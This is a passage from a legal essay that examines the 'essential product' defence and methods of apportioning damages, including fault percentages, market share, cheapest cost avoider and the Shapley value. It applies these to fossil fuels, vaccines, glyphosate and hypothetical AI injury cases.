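A company that cannot pass the blame to a customer, a business partner or a regulator can still argue that society needs its product. Chevron's general counsel, R. Hewitt Pate, made this argument in 2018 after a federal judge dismissed climate suits by Oakland and San Francisco against five oil companies. "Reliable, affordable energy is not a public nuisance but a public necessity," he said, according to Planetizen's *Big Oil Wins Climate Change Lawsuits*.

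No single legal doctrine corresponds to the essential-product defence. It is a family of five arguments:

1. The product does more good than harm.
2. The company only supplied what people demanded, and a competitor would otherwise have done so.
3. Liability would drive suppliers away, and everybody would lose the product.
4. The state itself relies on the product.
5. With so many users, some harm is unavoidable.

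Companies often combine the claim that their product is valuable with the claim that a lawsuit would end its supply. The two claims depend on different facts, so the first can be true while the second is false.

### Weighing benefits against harm

Benefits matter in public nuisance law because an interference with the public's rights must be unreasonable to count as a nuisance. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law that courts often follow, judges weigh how serious the harm is against how useful the conduct is.

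Judge William Alsup began to weigh the benefits of fossil fuels against their harms in *City of Oakland v. BP P.L.C.* (2018), a climate suit in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He accepted that burning fossil fuels had warmed the planet and raised the seas, but added that coal and oil had powered the industrial revolution and that everybody had benefited. He asked whether it would be fair to "place the blame for global warming on those who supplied what we demanded".

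Alsup left that question open. He dismissed the suits on other grounds, chiefly that Congress had given the problem of greenhouse gases to the Environmental Protection Agency. He added in his closing passage, reproduced in LSU Law's *Judge dismisses City of Oakland climate case based on nuisance* (2018), that a worldwide problem with worldwide benefits belonged with elected politicians. The Ninth Circuit vacated the dismissal in *City of Oakland v. BP PLC* (2020) because it disagreed that the claim arose under federal law. According to Climate Case Chart's *People of State of California v. BP p.l.c*, in October 2022 a judge granted the cities' renewed request to return to state court.

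A product's total benefits are a weak defence because a lawsuit rarely puts all of them at risk. Suppose the pharmacy chain's app saves customers $50 million a year in time and travel, and its wrong answers cost them $2 million, so the app is worth having. Suppose also that a pharmacist's check would cost $500,000 a year and prevent $1.5 million of the harm. Removing the check was unreasonable, however large the app's benefits, because customers would have kept nearly all of them with the check in place.

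Under another Restatement rule, conduct that does serious harm can be unreasonable even if its benefits are greater, if the company could pay for the harm and stay in business. Alsup did not apply this rule, but he remarked in a footnote that by the time the cities had paid for sea walls, the oil companies "will still be in business and will be good for any liability". That remark hurts the companies' case more than his famous question helps it.

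*A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes the benefit argument for AI with the example of an app that refuses to produce illegal content but eventually produces it for a user who keeps manipulating the app. Getting the risk close to zero might mean refusing whole categories of requests, which would make the app far less valuable. The firm therefore wants to require victims to show that a safer design existed and that its benefits outweighed its costs. That is the right comparison, and it would not protect a company that skipped a cheap precaution.

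### Supplying what people asked for

Alsup's question contains the best case for the demand argument. Drivers, airlines and households willingly burned most of the fuel that oil companies sold.

But a company can shape the demand it meets. The cities alleged that the oil companies had long known of the danger and still ran advertising that played down global warming and attacked climate scientists. Drivers' demand for petrol does not account for that advertising. But the cities' lawyer told Judge Alsup that the alleged deception was only a "plus factor" and that selling fuel while knowing its effects was enough for a nuisance. On that theory almost any informed seller of fossil fuels would be liable, so the judge naturally asked about everyone who had bought them.

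Alsup suspected that the lawyers had played down the deception to avoid the constitutional protection for speech that aims to influence public policy. Plaintiffs do face a hard choice, because defendants can answer a claim about deception with a free-speech defence and a claim about sales by replying that the plaintiffs bought the product too. Boulder's lawyer chose to argue deception at the Supreme Court in October 2026.

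The defence that a competitor would have supplied the product instead fails because it would excuse every competitor as well. Thompson made the same point about officials. The German judges in the RWE case were also not persuaded by the public's need for electricity.

For AI, the demand argument is mostly implied. Andreessen Horowitz wants courts to presume that users are liable for what they prompt a model to produce, unless the fault clearly lies with the developer. That presumption makes sense if the developer merely answered a request. OpenAI's response to the Raine family used different arguments. The passages in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* list misuse, unauthorised use and unforeseeable use, and do not suggest that society needs ChatGPT. The two defences are also hard to combine, because a company that says it gave people what they wanted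 will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen those wants.

Anthropic has used a version of the competitor argument to explain why it builds advanced models. The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the forefront. That is a reason to enter the market, and it holds only while the company is more careful than whoever would replace it. So the argument does not help a developer answer a victim's claim that it ignored its own tests.

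### Would liability stop the supply?

Vaccines provide the best evidence for this argument. Justice Antonin Scalia described the history in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). In the 1970s and 1980s many people blamed the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough for disabilities in children. Its makers faced nine product liability suits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers stopped selling it. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, shortages followed. In 1986 Congress set up a compensation fund and protected manufacturers from many lawsuits.

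Nuclear power supplies a second precedent. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits liability for reactor accidents, in 1957, after companies testified that they would not take part without a limit. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the act in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978), and Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the record "fully supports" the need for a limit.

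The nuclear evidence is weaker than the vaccine evidence. Two vaccine makers had left the market, whereas much of the nuclear case came from executives predicting what their companies would do without a law that would save them money. Such protection is also hard to withdraw. The nuclear scheme was meant to help a young industry. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), Congress has since extended it five times, most recently to 2065, 108 years after it began, and the industry still considers the liability limit essential for building new reactors.

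In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court accepted the argument with hardly any evidence. A 77-year-old tenant had fallen on his building's dark stairs during New York City's 1977 blackout. A jury in another case had already found that the electricity company, Consolidated Edison, caused the blackout through gross negligence. The court still held that the company owed the tenant nothing, because his landlord was the customer for the lighting on the stairs and the judges feared the cost of claims from a whole city. That fear led them to protect the company because its failure had hurt so many people. A dissenting judge objected that nobody had shown the claims would ruin the company.

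A better approach is to make the supplier prove the danger with figures. The American Prospect's *Bayer Turns Over Every Stone to Stiff Roundup Cancer Victims* (2026) reports that Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, earned $2.9 billion from glyphosate in 2025 and had $11.25 billion in liabilities for litigation of all kinds. Those liabilities equal about four years of glyphosate sales, compared with 200 years of sales for Lederle. The litigation has hurt Bayer badly and kept it unprofitable for three years, but it was still selling glyphosate eight years after the first big verdict.

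Andreessen Horowitz predicts that liability could "dramatically suppress AI development" if plaintiffs consistently win cases in which a user misused a general-purpose tool. Even then, it expects the largest companies to survive. Its concern is therefore partly about competition, since startups have less money for lawyers. But its remedies include a cap on damages for AI claims, which would protect the largest companies too. The firm gives no example of a developer that has left the market, and it has a financial interest in the result because it invests in the companies that would be sued.

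The firm also expects developers to cut features and restrict who can use their products. Some of these changes would be a loss, for instance if a model stopped discussing symptoms with people who cannot afford a doctor. But liability is meant to bring about others, such as keeping children away from a companion chatbot that its maker has not tested for use by children.

Ramakrishnan, one of van der Merwe's co-authors on tort law, warns that fear of being sued can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. In the pharmacy case, the developer's own tests are the best evidence against it, and the customer's lawyers would have had less evidence if it had tested nothing. Andreessen Horowitz suggests protecting companies that promptly report a model's failures to a federal agency. If the protection covers only the report, and victims can still sue over the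 failure itself, it addresses this worry with little harm to victims.

### When the state relies on the product

The one solid support for this argument in American law is the government contractor defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected companies from liability when they build military equipment to a design the government has approved. The equipment must match the design, and the company must have warned the government of any dangers that the company knew about and the government did not. Without this protection, contractors would raise their prices, and the government would pay for its own policy choices.

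The defence does not cover everything a supplier does for the government. Several companies made Agent Orange, a weedkiller the US military sprayed in Vietnam. After settling with veterans who said dioxin, a toxic impurity, had made them ill, two companies asked the government to reimburse them. In 1995 the U.S. Department of Justice replied that the government had specified the weedkiller's ingredients but not the dioxin. The amount of dioxin depended on how each company made the product, and one of them, Hercules, had changed its methods to get rid of it.

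The companies also relied on section 707 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president give government orders priority. Under section 707, nobody is liable for an act that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the act. The Justice Department argued that the section protects a company only against claims by customers whose orders it had to delay. The Supreme Court ruled against the companies in 1996 without deciding how far section 707 reaches.

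President Trump revived the question on 18 February 2026 with an order on weedkillers, *Executive Order 14387* (Federal Register, 2026). He found that elemental phosphorus is vital to defence because the military needs it for smoke and incendiary devices and manufacturers need it for semiconductors. Phosphorus is also used to make glyphosate, which he called a cornerstone of American farming with no direct substitute. He noted that only one domestic company makes either. The order "confers all immunity provided for in section 707".

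Only the phosphorus half of the order argues from the state's reliance, because the military uses phosphorus. A president can declare that glyphosate matters to national security, but its users are still farmers, not the state. For the weedkiller, Trump was arguing that the public benefits from cheap food and that a sole producer might fail. The Breakthrough Institute's *Supreme Court Ruling Helps Preserve Farmers’ Access to Glyphosate* (2026) similarly argues that farmers' alternatives are more expensive and more harmful.

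Lawyers disagree about whether the order blocks suits by people with cancer. Whitney Ray Di Bona, a consumer safety attorney quoted in The American Prospect, says that section 707 has usually concerned contract disputes and that its reach is uncertain. William Boyd, a law professor at UCLA, fears that the order gives Bayer almost complete protection from new claims. The closest precedent is from the pandemic. *New COVID-19 Defense Production Act (DPA) Actions*, by Cecire, Peters and Hart, reports that a federal court rejected Tyson Foods' reliance on a 2020 order about meat plants but did not decide whether the immunity can cover injury claims.

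The Justice Department's 1995 reading seems right. An order to produce more glyphosate may force a company to disappoint other customers, but it does not force the company to hide a danger. Some senators want to settle the matter with a bill to overturn the order, Common Dreams' *Heinrich, Booker Push No Immunity for Glyphosate Bill* reports. The Supreme Court's pre-emption ruling in June has already blocked many warning claims, so the order matters most for the claims that remain.

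A product's importance cannot settle who should pay for the harm it causes. Fortune (2026) reports that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, has repeatedly said glyphosate causes cancer, but also accepts that the order was necessary for food supply and national security. If he is right on both points, the country needs a product that makes some people ill, and somebody still has to pay for their treatment.

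The government has handled its nuclear contractors better. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the Department of Energy can cover all their liability for an accident, up to $16.6 billion, so the public pays for accidents in work done on its behalf. The department can also fine contractors for safety violations, and their employees can face prosecution for deliberate ones.

Nobody appears to have used the state's reliance on AI as a defence in an AI injury case, and Andreessen Horowitz does not make this argument in its guide. But governments increasingly use AI for national defence, and a president could issue an order for AI models like the one for glyphosate.

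### Harm that nobody can prevent

Comment k, a note to the Restatement's section on defective products, is the main legal support for the argument from unavoidable harm. It covers products that nobody yet knows how to make safe for their ordinary use. Its main example, in the text reproduced in The Climate Change and Public Health Law Site's *Comment k* (2002), is the Pasteur rabies vaccine, which often had serious side effects but was justified because rabies leads to a dreadful death. The seller of such a product escapes strict liability if it prepared the product properly and gave proper warnings.

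The Idaho Supreme Court held in *Toner v. Lederle Laboratories* (1987) that comment k does not protect a negligent manufacturer. The jury had found that Lederle's vaccine paralysed a child, Kevin Toner. It had rejected the strict liability claim but found Lederle negligent.

The defence also does not automatically cover a whole class of products. In *White v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc* (1988), the Ohio Supreme Court held that courts must decide case by case whether a drug or vaccine is unavoidably unsafe, but its judges disagreed about the whooping cough vaccine in that case. Scholars have criticised the rule. Page, in *Generic Product Risks*, finds comment k too ambiguous to be much use and argues for strict liability. Henderson and Twerski (2023), in *Drug Design Liability*, want courts to let it fall out of use.

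Whether a court finds a harm avoidable depends largely on what it treats as fixed. In *Bruesewitz*, the justices interpreted the 1986 vaccine law, which protects manufacturers from liability for "unavoidable" side effects. Scalia observed that a different vaccine could always have avoided the side effect, so he took the existing design as given and held that the law bars every claim that a vaccine's design is defective. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, would have called a side effect unavoidable only if no feasible design could have removed it without compromising the vaccine's cost and usefulness.

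If a court took an AI model as given, almost any false answer would count as unavoidable, since every current model gives some. If it asked what else the developer and the deployer could feasibly have done, many false answers would count as avoidable. Sotomayor's approach suits AI better, because Scalia relied on federal agencies working to improve vaccines and a fund that pays injured people, and AI has neither.

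A large number of users does not make harm any less avoidable. Suppose a chatbot has a billion conversations a week and one in a million leads to an injury. That is 1,000 injuries a week, and no company could reduce the number to zero. But suppose a safeguard costing $1 million a week would prevent 600 of them. It would cost a tenth of a cent per conversation, or about $1,700 for each injury prevented. The company could call only the other 400 unavoidable. A small company might find the same safeguard too expensive, so scale often strengthens the case against the supplier.

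Andreessen Horowitz comes close to the argument from unavoidable harm when it warns against designing for near-zero risk. Few plaintiffs ask for that, however.

### Cigarettes, opioids and fossil fuels

| Industry | Claim to be essential | What companies have paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | None worth making, since an addict's craving is not a social need | Mostly deception and failure to warn |
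| Opioids | Strong for surgery and severe pain, weak for careless or misleading sales | Settlements over marketing, distribution and dispensing |
| Fossil fuels | The strongest, since most transport and much heating still depend on them | No damages in a climate suit as of May 2025 |

The strength of the argument that a product is essential does not fully explain these results. Alsup noted in 2018 that only one court had accepted a public nuisance claim against a tobacco company, though cigarettes are the least necessary of the three products. Opioid companies agreed to pay billions even though doctors could not do without their drugs. Fossil fuel companies have avoided paying partly because of disputes over causation and federal law, which have little to do with how much people need energy.

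AI does not fit neatly into any row, because one model can have both essential and trivial uses. A hospital may depend on a model to read scans while the same model powers a flirtatious companion for teenagers. The developer cannot use the hospital's need to defend the companion, just as morphine's value after surgery did not justify telling doctors that opioids were safe for everyone with back pain.

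### The product and how the company sold it

Someone judging the defence should ask whether the product could have existed without the conduct that caused the harm. If it could not, the lawsuit is in effect against the product itself, and the product's benefits matter. If it could, the benefits are nearly irrelevant. For example, society's need for painkillers does little to excuse a pharmacy that ignores suspicious prescriptions, because pharmacies can supply painkillers without doing that.

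Most current AI suits challenge companies' conduct. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes how Megan Garcia, in her suit over her son's death, criticises a chatbot's humanlike design and lack of safeguards. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs asks a court to make OpenAI obey the state's consumer protection law and stop particular practices. Lawfare has published an argument for applying product liability to AI on the grounds that it makes companies pay for avoidable harm.

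Insurance Journal reports that after the Raine family sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and alerts for when a teenager may be in distress. ChatGPT remained available after the change, so the controls were compatible with the product. This does not prove that they would have saved Adam Raine. Courts also limit the use of later improvements as evidence to avoid discouraging companies from making them, though California allows such evidence in strict liability cases.

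In the pharmacy case, the defence clearly should not reduce either company's share of the fault, because both could have taken precautions without giving up the app. The developer could have described the known error in a plain email instead of a technical annex, and the chain could have kept the pharmacist's check. If the wrong dose had instead come from a rare combination of medicines that no reasonable test would have caught, comment k would be a sensible reason to spare both companies strict liability, provided they had warned customers that such errors occur.

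### Bans, punitive damages and compensation

The defence is most persuasive against a ban. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), neighbours of a cement plant complained of dirt, smoke and vibration. The court agreed that the plant was a nuisance but declined to close it, because closing it would have cost far more than the neighbours had lost. It let the plant keep operating if the company paid the neighbours for the permanent damage. A court could treat an essential AI service similarly, leaving it running but ordering specific repairs and making the company pay.

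The defence has some force against punitive damages, since a ruinous penalty could have the same effect as a ban. But the 1986 vaccine law, which Congress passed to rescue an essential product, still allows punitive damages against a manufacturer that committed fraud or wrongfully withheld information. There is also a reason to punish makers of essential products more readily, which is that customers who depend on a product cannot leave a company that mistreats them. For similar reasons, judges traditionally required railways to take especially great care of their passengers.

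The defence is weakest on compensation, because excusing the supplier does not remove the loss. NPR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026) reports Justice Jackson's complaint, in her dissent from the Roundup ruling, that the majority "leaves Durnell without a remedy". The schemes that protect essential products differ greatly in the compensation they provide.

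| Scheme | What the supplier gains | What the victim gets | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine law, 1986 | No design claims, and limits on warning claims and punitive damages | Compensation without proving fault | Buyers, through a tax on each dose |
| Price-Anderson Act, 1957 | A limit of about $16.3 billion per accident | Money up to the limit, with most defences waived after a severe release | Reactor owners, then whoever Congress chooses |
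| Glyphosate order, 2026 | Possibly immunity from new claims | Nothing | The victim |
| Andreessen Horowitz's proposal for AI | Capped damages, a deadline for claims and no liability for other firms' shares | Damages up to the cap | The company, with the victim bearing the rest |

The vaccine scheme treats victims best, at least in design. Someone who develops an injury on the official list within the stated time after vaccination does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it. A special master, who acts as a judge, normally decides within 240 days, and the fund pays lawyers even for many unsuccessful claims. But it paid nothing for Hannah Bruesewitz, whose parents said that a vaccine had caused her seizures and developmental delay. It paid $126,800 towards their lawyers' fees, and the Supreme Court then barred their suit over the vaccine's design.

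After an accident, the nuclear scheme collects up to $500 million from the plant's insurance, then up to $165.9 million for each of 95 reactors. That has been ample so far. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the payments and legal costs for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island at about $71 million. But the 2011 Fukushima disaster did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the scheme's limit for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion, so Congress would have to decide whether to cover the other $42 billion or more.

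In the Duke Power case, a lower court had struck down the limit on nuclear liability partly because it made victims carry a burden while all of society benefited, and because it encouraged carelessness. The Supreme Court answered that victims gained a guaranteed fund and a waiver of defences. It did not expect carelessness, since regulators examine every reactor in detail and a utility would probably suffer the largest loss in an accident. Neither safeguard exists for AI, because the United States has no comparable licensing process and a developer does not lose its data centre when its chatbot gives a fatal answer.

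Andreessen Horowitz cites the vaccine law as a model for limiting claims, but its guide proposes no fund. In the pharmacy case, suppose that a legislature excused the developer, that each party owed only its own share, and that the regulator was immune. The customer would collect $350,000 from the chain on a loss of $1 million. If the app had two million users, a fund could replace the developer's $400,000 by charging each of them 20 cents. But a flat charge would make customers of careful developers pay for the mistakes of careless ones, so the fund should charge more for products that injure more people.

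## Turning findings of fault into shares and payments

The jury in the pharmacy case rejects every excuse and puts 40% of the fault on the developer, 35% on the chain, 10% on the customer and 15% on the regulator, for a loss of $1 million. The customer could still receive anywhere from $400,000 to $900,000, depending on the state's law and the chain's finances.

| Rule and circumstances | Developer pays | Chain pays | Customer collects |
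|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, immune regulator on the verdict form | $400,000 | $350,000 | $750,000 |
| Several liability, regulator left off the form | $470,588 | $411,765 | $882,353 |
| Joint and several liability | Up to $900,000 | Up to $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Several liability, regulator on the form, chain bankrupt | $400,000 | Nothing | $400,000 |
| Joint and several liability, chain bankrupt | $900,000 | Nothing | $900,000 |

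Jurors enter their percentages on the verdict form. If the judge leaves the regulator off it, the other shares add up to 85%, so the court divides each by 0.85. The developer's 40% becomes 47.1%, the chain's 35% becomes 41.2% and the customer's 10% becomes 11.8%.

Some courts take a middle course and spread an uncollectible share among the remaining parties. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, a California appeals court rejected an equal split of an insolvent party's share and instead scaled up the solvent parties' shares in proportion, from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. The customer and the developer also start at 10% and 40%. If the chain went bankrupt and a court spread both its share and the immune regulator's this way, the customer would bear $200,000 and the developer would owe $800,000.

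### What a percentage of fault measures

Percentages of fault compare how badly the parties behaved. A jury can use them to treat hiding a known error as worse than ignoring advice, which no formula based on causation alone can do. But each party's percentage depends on which other parties are listed. Leaving the regulator off the form raises the customer's share by almost two points, even though the customer's conduct is the same.

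The result can also depend on whether a court treats two parties as one. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. Because an employer is liable for its employees' carelessness at work, the court added the two figures to get 64%, which passed the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. A pharmacy chain that ran its app through a separate subsidiary might face a similar argument.

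Thresholds like Pennsylvania's could tempt jurors to adjust their percentages to get the payment they want. Nguyen and colleagues told some mock jurors about such a threshold and showed them how each percentage would affect the money. Only 10 of 258 answers then crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 from jurors who had not heard of it. One juror cut the victim's fault from 50%, which would have barred any compensation, to 49%, and gave almost the same explanation as before. Another raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51%. Most jurors don't seem to do this, but lawyers have reason to look carefully at any finding that lands one point past a threshold.

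Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), courts will divide fault by percentage between developers and deployers when an automated decision leads to unlawful discrimination. The law adds no joint and several liability beyond what already exists. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

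### Equal shares and market shares

Equal shares require only a list of who contributed, but they ignore what each party did. In the pharmacy case, each of the four parties would bear $250,000, so the customer's share would rise from 10% to 25%. The companies could also change the result by involving more firms. If the chain had hired a contractor to build the app, and the contractor had also been careless, the developer's share would drop from 25% to 20%.

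Dividing liability by market share addresses a different problem, in which the victim knows what kind of product did the harm but not who made it. From the 1940s to 1971, American companies sold a synthetic hormone, DES, to prevent miscarriages. Some daughters of women who took it later developed cancer. Judith Sindell, who blamed the drug for her tumour, could not identify the maker of her mother's pills because about 200 companies had made DES from the same formula.

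In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California started from a 1948 case about two hunters who had both carelessly fired towards a third man. Nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye, so each hunter was liable for all the damages unless he could prove that the shot was not his. But Sindell had sued only a few of the 200 companies that made DES, and the one that made her mother's pills might not have been among them. The majority therefore required her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES that her mother might have taken. Each company would then owe a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES only after Sindell was born.

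Sindell's lawyers said that Eli Lilly and five or six other companies had made 90% of the drug. On a $1 million loss, those companies would owe $900,000 between them, and a company with 2% of the market would owe $20,000. Justice Frank Richardson objected in dissent that a company might have to pay when it had probably played no part in the injury. That is true of any single case, but if 1,000 women with equal losses sued, the company with 2% of the market would pay the equivalent of 20 full losses, about the number it caused.

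The method works because every pill carried the same risk. It does not help in the pharmacy case, where everyone knows which model gave the answer and a developer's market share has no bearing on its blame for one wrong dose. It would fit better if several websites ran the same downloadable voice-cloning model and a fraudster used one of them, but no one could tell which. A court could then divide the victim's loss in proportion to the number of recordings each site produced. This would still be unfair to a site that checked its customers' identities if the others did not.

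### The cheapest precaution

Guido Calabresi, a law professor at Yale, proposed looking for the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) proposes putting the loss on whoever was best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of preventing them, and to act on the comparison. The court would not have to decide whether that party had behaved badly.

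In the pharmacy case, the developer was the cheapest cost avoider and would owe the whole $1 million. It already knew about the error and could have reported it in a plain email. The customer could have asked a pharmacist in ten minutes, but did not know which answer was wrong. If each of the app's two million users had to check one answer, it would take them more than 330,000 hours in total. If the error had come from the chain's own instructions to the model, the chain would probably owe the money instead.

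*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that when several parties can each reduce a risk, any that escapes liability will tend to invest too little in safety. If the developer always paid, the chain would save money by dropping the pharmacist's check, which also catches errors the developer never found.

Courts may also struggle to identify the cheaper cost avoider. Mario Rizzo's *The Economics of Strict Liability* lists this among the elusive problems that courts should not have to solve, because technology is uncertain and social cost has no objective measure. AI strengthens this objection, since a fix that is expensive this year may be cheap the next. The test is most useful for a known flaw with an obvious remedy, and much less useful when a court would have to guess what better training might have cost.

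### Averaging over every order

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide what a group achieves together among its members. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) applies it to damages. The calculation adds the parties' lapses one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, it charges each party with the harm that its lapse adds to the harm from the earlier lapses. A party's share is the average of its charges across all the orders.

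This example excludes the regulator and assumes that the injury required lapses by the developer, the deployer and the user. No harm occurs until the last lapse, so the party that comes last in an order adds the entire $1 million. The three parties can be ordered in six ways, and each comes last in two of them, so each bears one third, or $333,333.

Suppose instead that the chain's check would only have sent a correction, which this customer would have ignored. Suppose also that a customer who asked in the shop would have been told the same wrong dose, because the staff looked it up in the app. The developer's error would still have been necessary for the injury, but either of the other lapses, combined with that error, would have been enough to cause it.

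| Order of lapses | Whose lapse adds the harm |
|---|---|
| Developer, chain, customer | Chain |
| Developer, customer, chain | Customer |
| Chain, developer, customer | Developer |
| Customer, developer, chain | Developer |
| Chain, customer, developer | Developer |
| Customer, chain, developer | Developer |

Adding the developer produces the harm in four of the six possible orders, so the developer bears two thirds ($666,667). The chain and the customer each bear one sixth ($166,667).

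These shares always add up to the whole loss. Removing one party at a time, as climate researchers do with emissions, does not guarantee that. On the changed facts, that method clears both the chain and the customer, because removing either one alone leaves the loss unchanged. Napel and Welter (2022), in *Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, recommend the Shapley value for firms that fixed prices together, partly because under it two firms with identical effects on the harm pay the same.

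Ferey and Dehez also propose that a party should pay at least the damage it would have done alone and at most the damage its participation added. On the changed facts, the chain's participation added nothing, because the customer's carelessness would have completed the injury anyway. The chain's upper limit is therefore zero, yet its Shapley share is $166,667. Ferey and Dehez warn that their findings for simple cases would not hold when there were more causes than the harm needed. Thompson's answer to officials who call themselves replaceable gives a reason to prefer the Shapley figure here, since otherwise the chain and the customer could each avoid paying by pointing to the other.

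The basic version also leaves out fault, so on the original facts the customer bears the same share as the developer. Ferey and Dehez allow a judge to correct this with weights. But if the judge weights the parties 40, 35 and 10, their shares are 47.1%, 41.2% and 11.8%, the same as when the regulator is missing from the verdict form. When every lapse was necessary, the calculation only rescales the judge's weights to total 100%. It helps more when the lapses played different causal roles or the harm happened in stages.

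Fixed shares can also weaken each party's reason to take care. Suppose the chain had to pay 30% of its customers' losses however careful it was. A pharmacist's check that cost $500,000 and prevented $1.5 million of harm would save the chain only $450,000, so the chain would drop it. A rule based on fault avoids this if a careful firm owes nothing. Ferey and Dehez acknowledge that their method doesn't necessarily give the best incentives. Creating those incentives may require the parties to pay more in total than the victim lost.

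### Harm that divides into stages

A court should first check whether it can separate the harm into parts with different causes. The English case *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001) shows how. Mrs Webb, whose leg had been weakened by polio in childhood, tripped on the badly kept forecourt of the bank where she worked. Doctors then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank settled her whole claim for £165,953 and sought a contribution from the hospital trust.

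The Court of Appeal valued the fall at £53,945 and the amputation at £112,008. The bank had to pay the full amount for the fall. It also had to pay 25% of the amount for the amputation, because its carelessness had sent her to the doctors. The hospital had to pay the other 75%.

| | Fall | Amputation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | £53,945 | £28,002 | £81,947 |
| Hospital trust | Nothing | £84,006 | £84,006 |

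Ferey and Dehez show that this is a weighted Shapley value. If the first wrongdoer does damage *d₁* and the second adds *d₂*, the first owes *d₁ + w₁d₂* and the second owes *w₂d₂*, where the weights *w₁* and *w₂* reflect their responsibility and add up to 1. Nobody pays for damage done before they became involved. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, the successor to the summary of American law used in nuisance cases, also recommends dividing damages first by causation and then by responsibility.

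The method suits AI accidents that get worse because somebody responds badly. Suppose a developer's faulty update deletes a shop's sales records, causing a loss of $200,000, and a hosting company then carelessly overwrites the backups, adding $800,000. If the two companies have equal weights, they split the added loss equally, so the developer owes $600,000 in total and the hosting company owes $400,000.

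Dividing the harm can also reduce what a single defendant owes. In a New Hampshire case, *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), a boy falling from a bridge grabbed exposed electric wires and was killed. The fall would have seriously hurt him anyway, so the electric company was responsible only for the extra harm. A company whose chatbot made an existing illness worse will probably argue that it owes only for the worsening.

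### When nobody can divide the harm

An overdose is one injury, and no one can say how much of it came from the developer's error and how much from the missing check. The outcome then depends on which side has to prove that the harm can be divided.

Two Ohio counties raised this in the opioid litigation. They asked Judge Polster to rule before trial that every company responsible for the crisis would owe the full cost of repairing it. In his opinion of September 2019 Polster declined, because the answer depended on evidence he had not yet heard. He drew on an Ohio Supreme Court case, *Pang v. Minch* (1990), for the procedure:

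1. The plaintiff must prove that each defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in producing a single injury.
2. Each defendant may then try to prove that the harm can be divided on a reasonable basis.
3. If the defendants fail, each of them may owe the whole.

Missing evidence therefore hurts the defendants once the plaintiff has completed the first step. This rule is sensible for AI because companies control most of the records. A developer might be able to use its logs to show that its model caused only some of a group of injuries, and it would risk paying for all of them if it had deleted those logs. The rule can be harsh on a minor contributor, though, because a "substantial factor" need not be a large one.

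Fault percentages do not make an injury divisible in this sense, since a jury can compare the parties' conduct even if nobody can separate the harm each caused. But legislatures can still make liability depend on the percentages. Under the Ohio statute that Polster considered, a defendant is jointly and severally liable for economic losses, such as medical bills, only if it bears more than 50% of the fault. Otherwise it owes only its own share.

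Suppose the pharmacy chain had obtained its exemption by deceiving the official, and the jury moved the regulator's 15% to the chain. The chain would have exactly 50% of the fault and would owe $500,000. If the jury moved one more percentage point from the developer to the chain, the chain could owe $900,000, assuming the loss was all economic.

Polster held that the statute did not cover money to abate a nuisance, because that money pays for future repairs and does not compensate for past injury. A county in his court could therefore seek the full clean-up cost from one company, while an injured resident suing for damages had to satisfy the 50% rule.

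### West Virginia changes its rule twice

West Virginia has moved from one end of the range to the other. Two judges overseeing the state's opioid cases set out that history in a July 2020 order. The table applies each rule to the pharmacy case, assuming that both companies can pay.

| When the claim arose | Whose fault counts | Who can owe the whole | Customer collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2005 | Everyone's | Any defendant at fault | $900,000 |
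| July 2005 to May 2015 | Only the parties in the case at the verdict | Defendants more than 30% at fault | $882,353 |
| Since 25 May 2015 | Everyone's, including people the victim could not sue | Nobody, with a few exceptions such as conspiracy | $750,000 |

The first change cost the customer less than $18,000 because both companies were above the 30% threshold. The second cost the customer more than $132,000 because the regulator's share was counted again and nobody had to pay it.

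The 2005 rule was a reasonable compromise for a supply chain because it spared small contributors from paying for everyone while keeping the main companies answerable for each other. However, it left out people who were at fault but not in court, so the developer's 40% would have counted as 47%. The 2015 rule removes that unfairness to companies but gives them a reason to blame as many absent people as possible. In the opioid cases, defendants filed notices blaming whole categories of outsiders, including criminals, doctors, health insurers and government officials.

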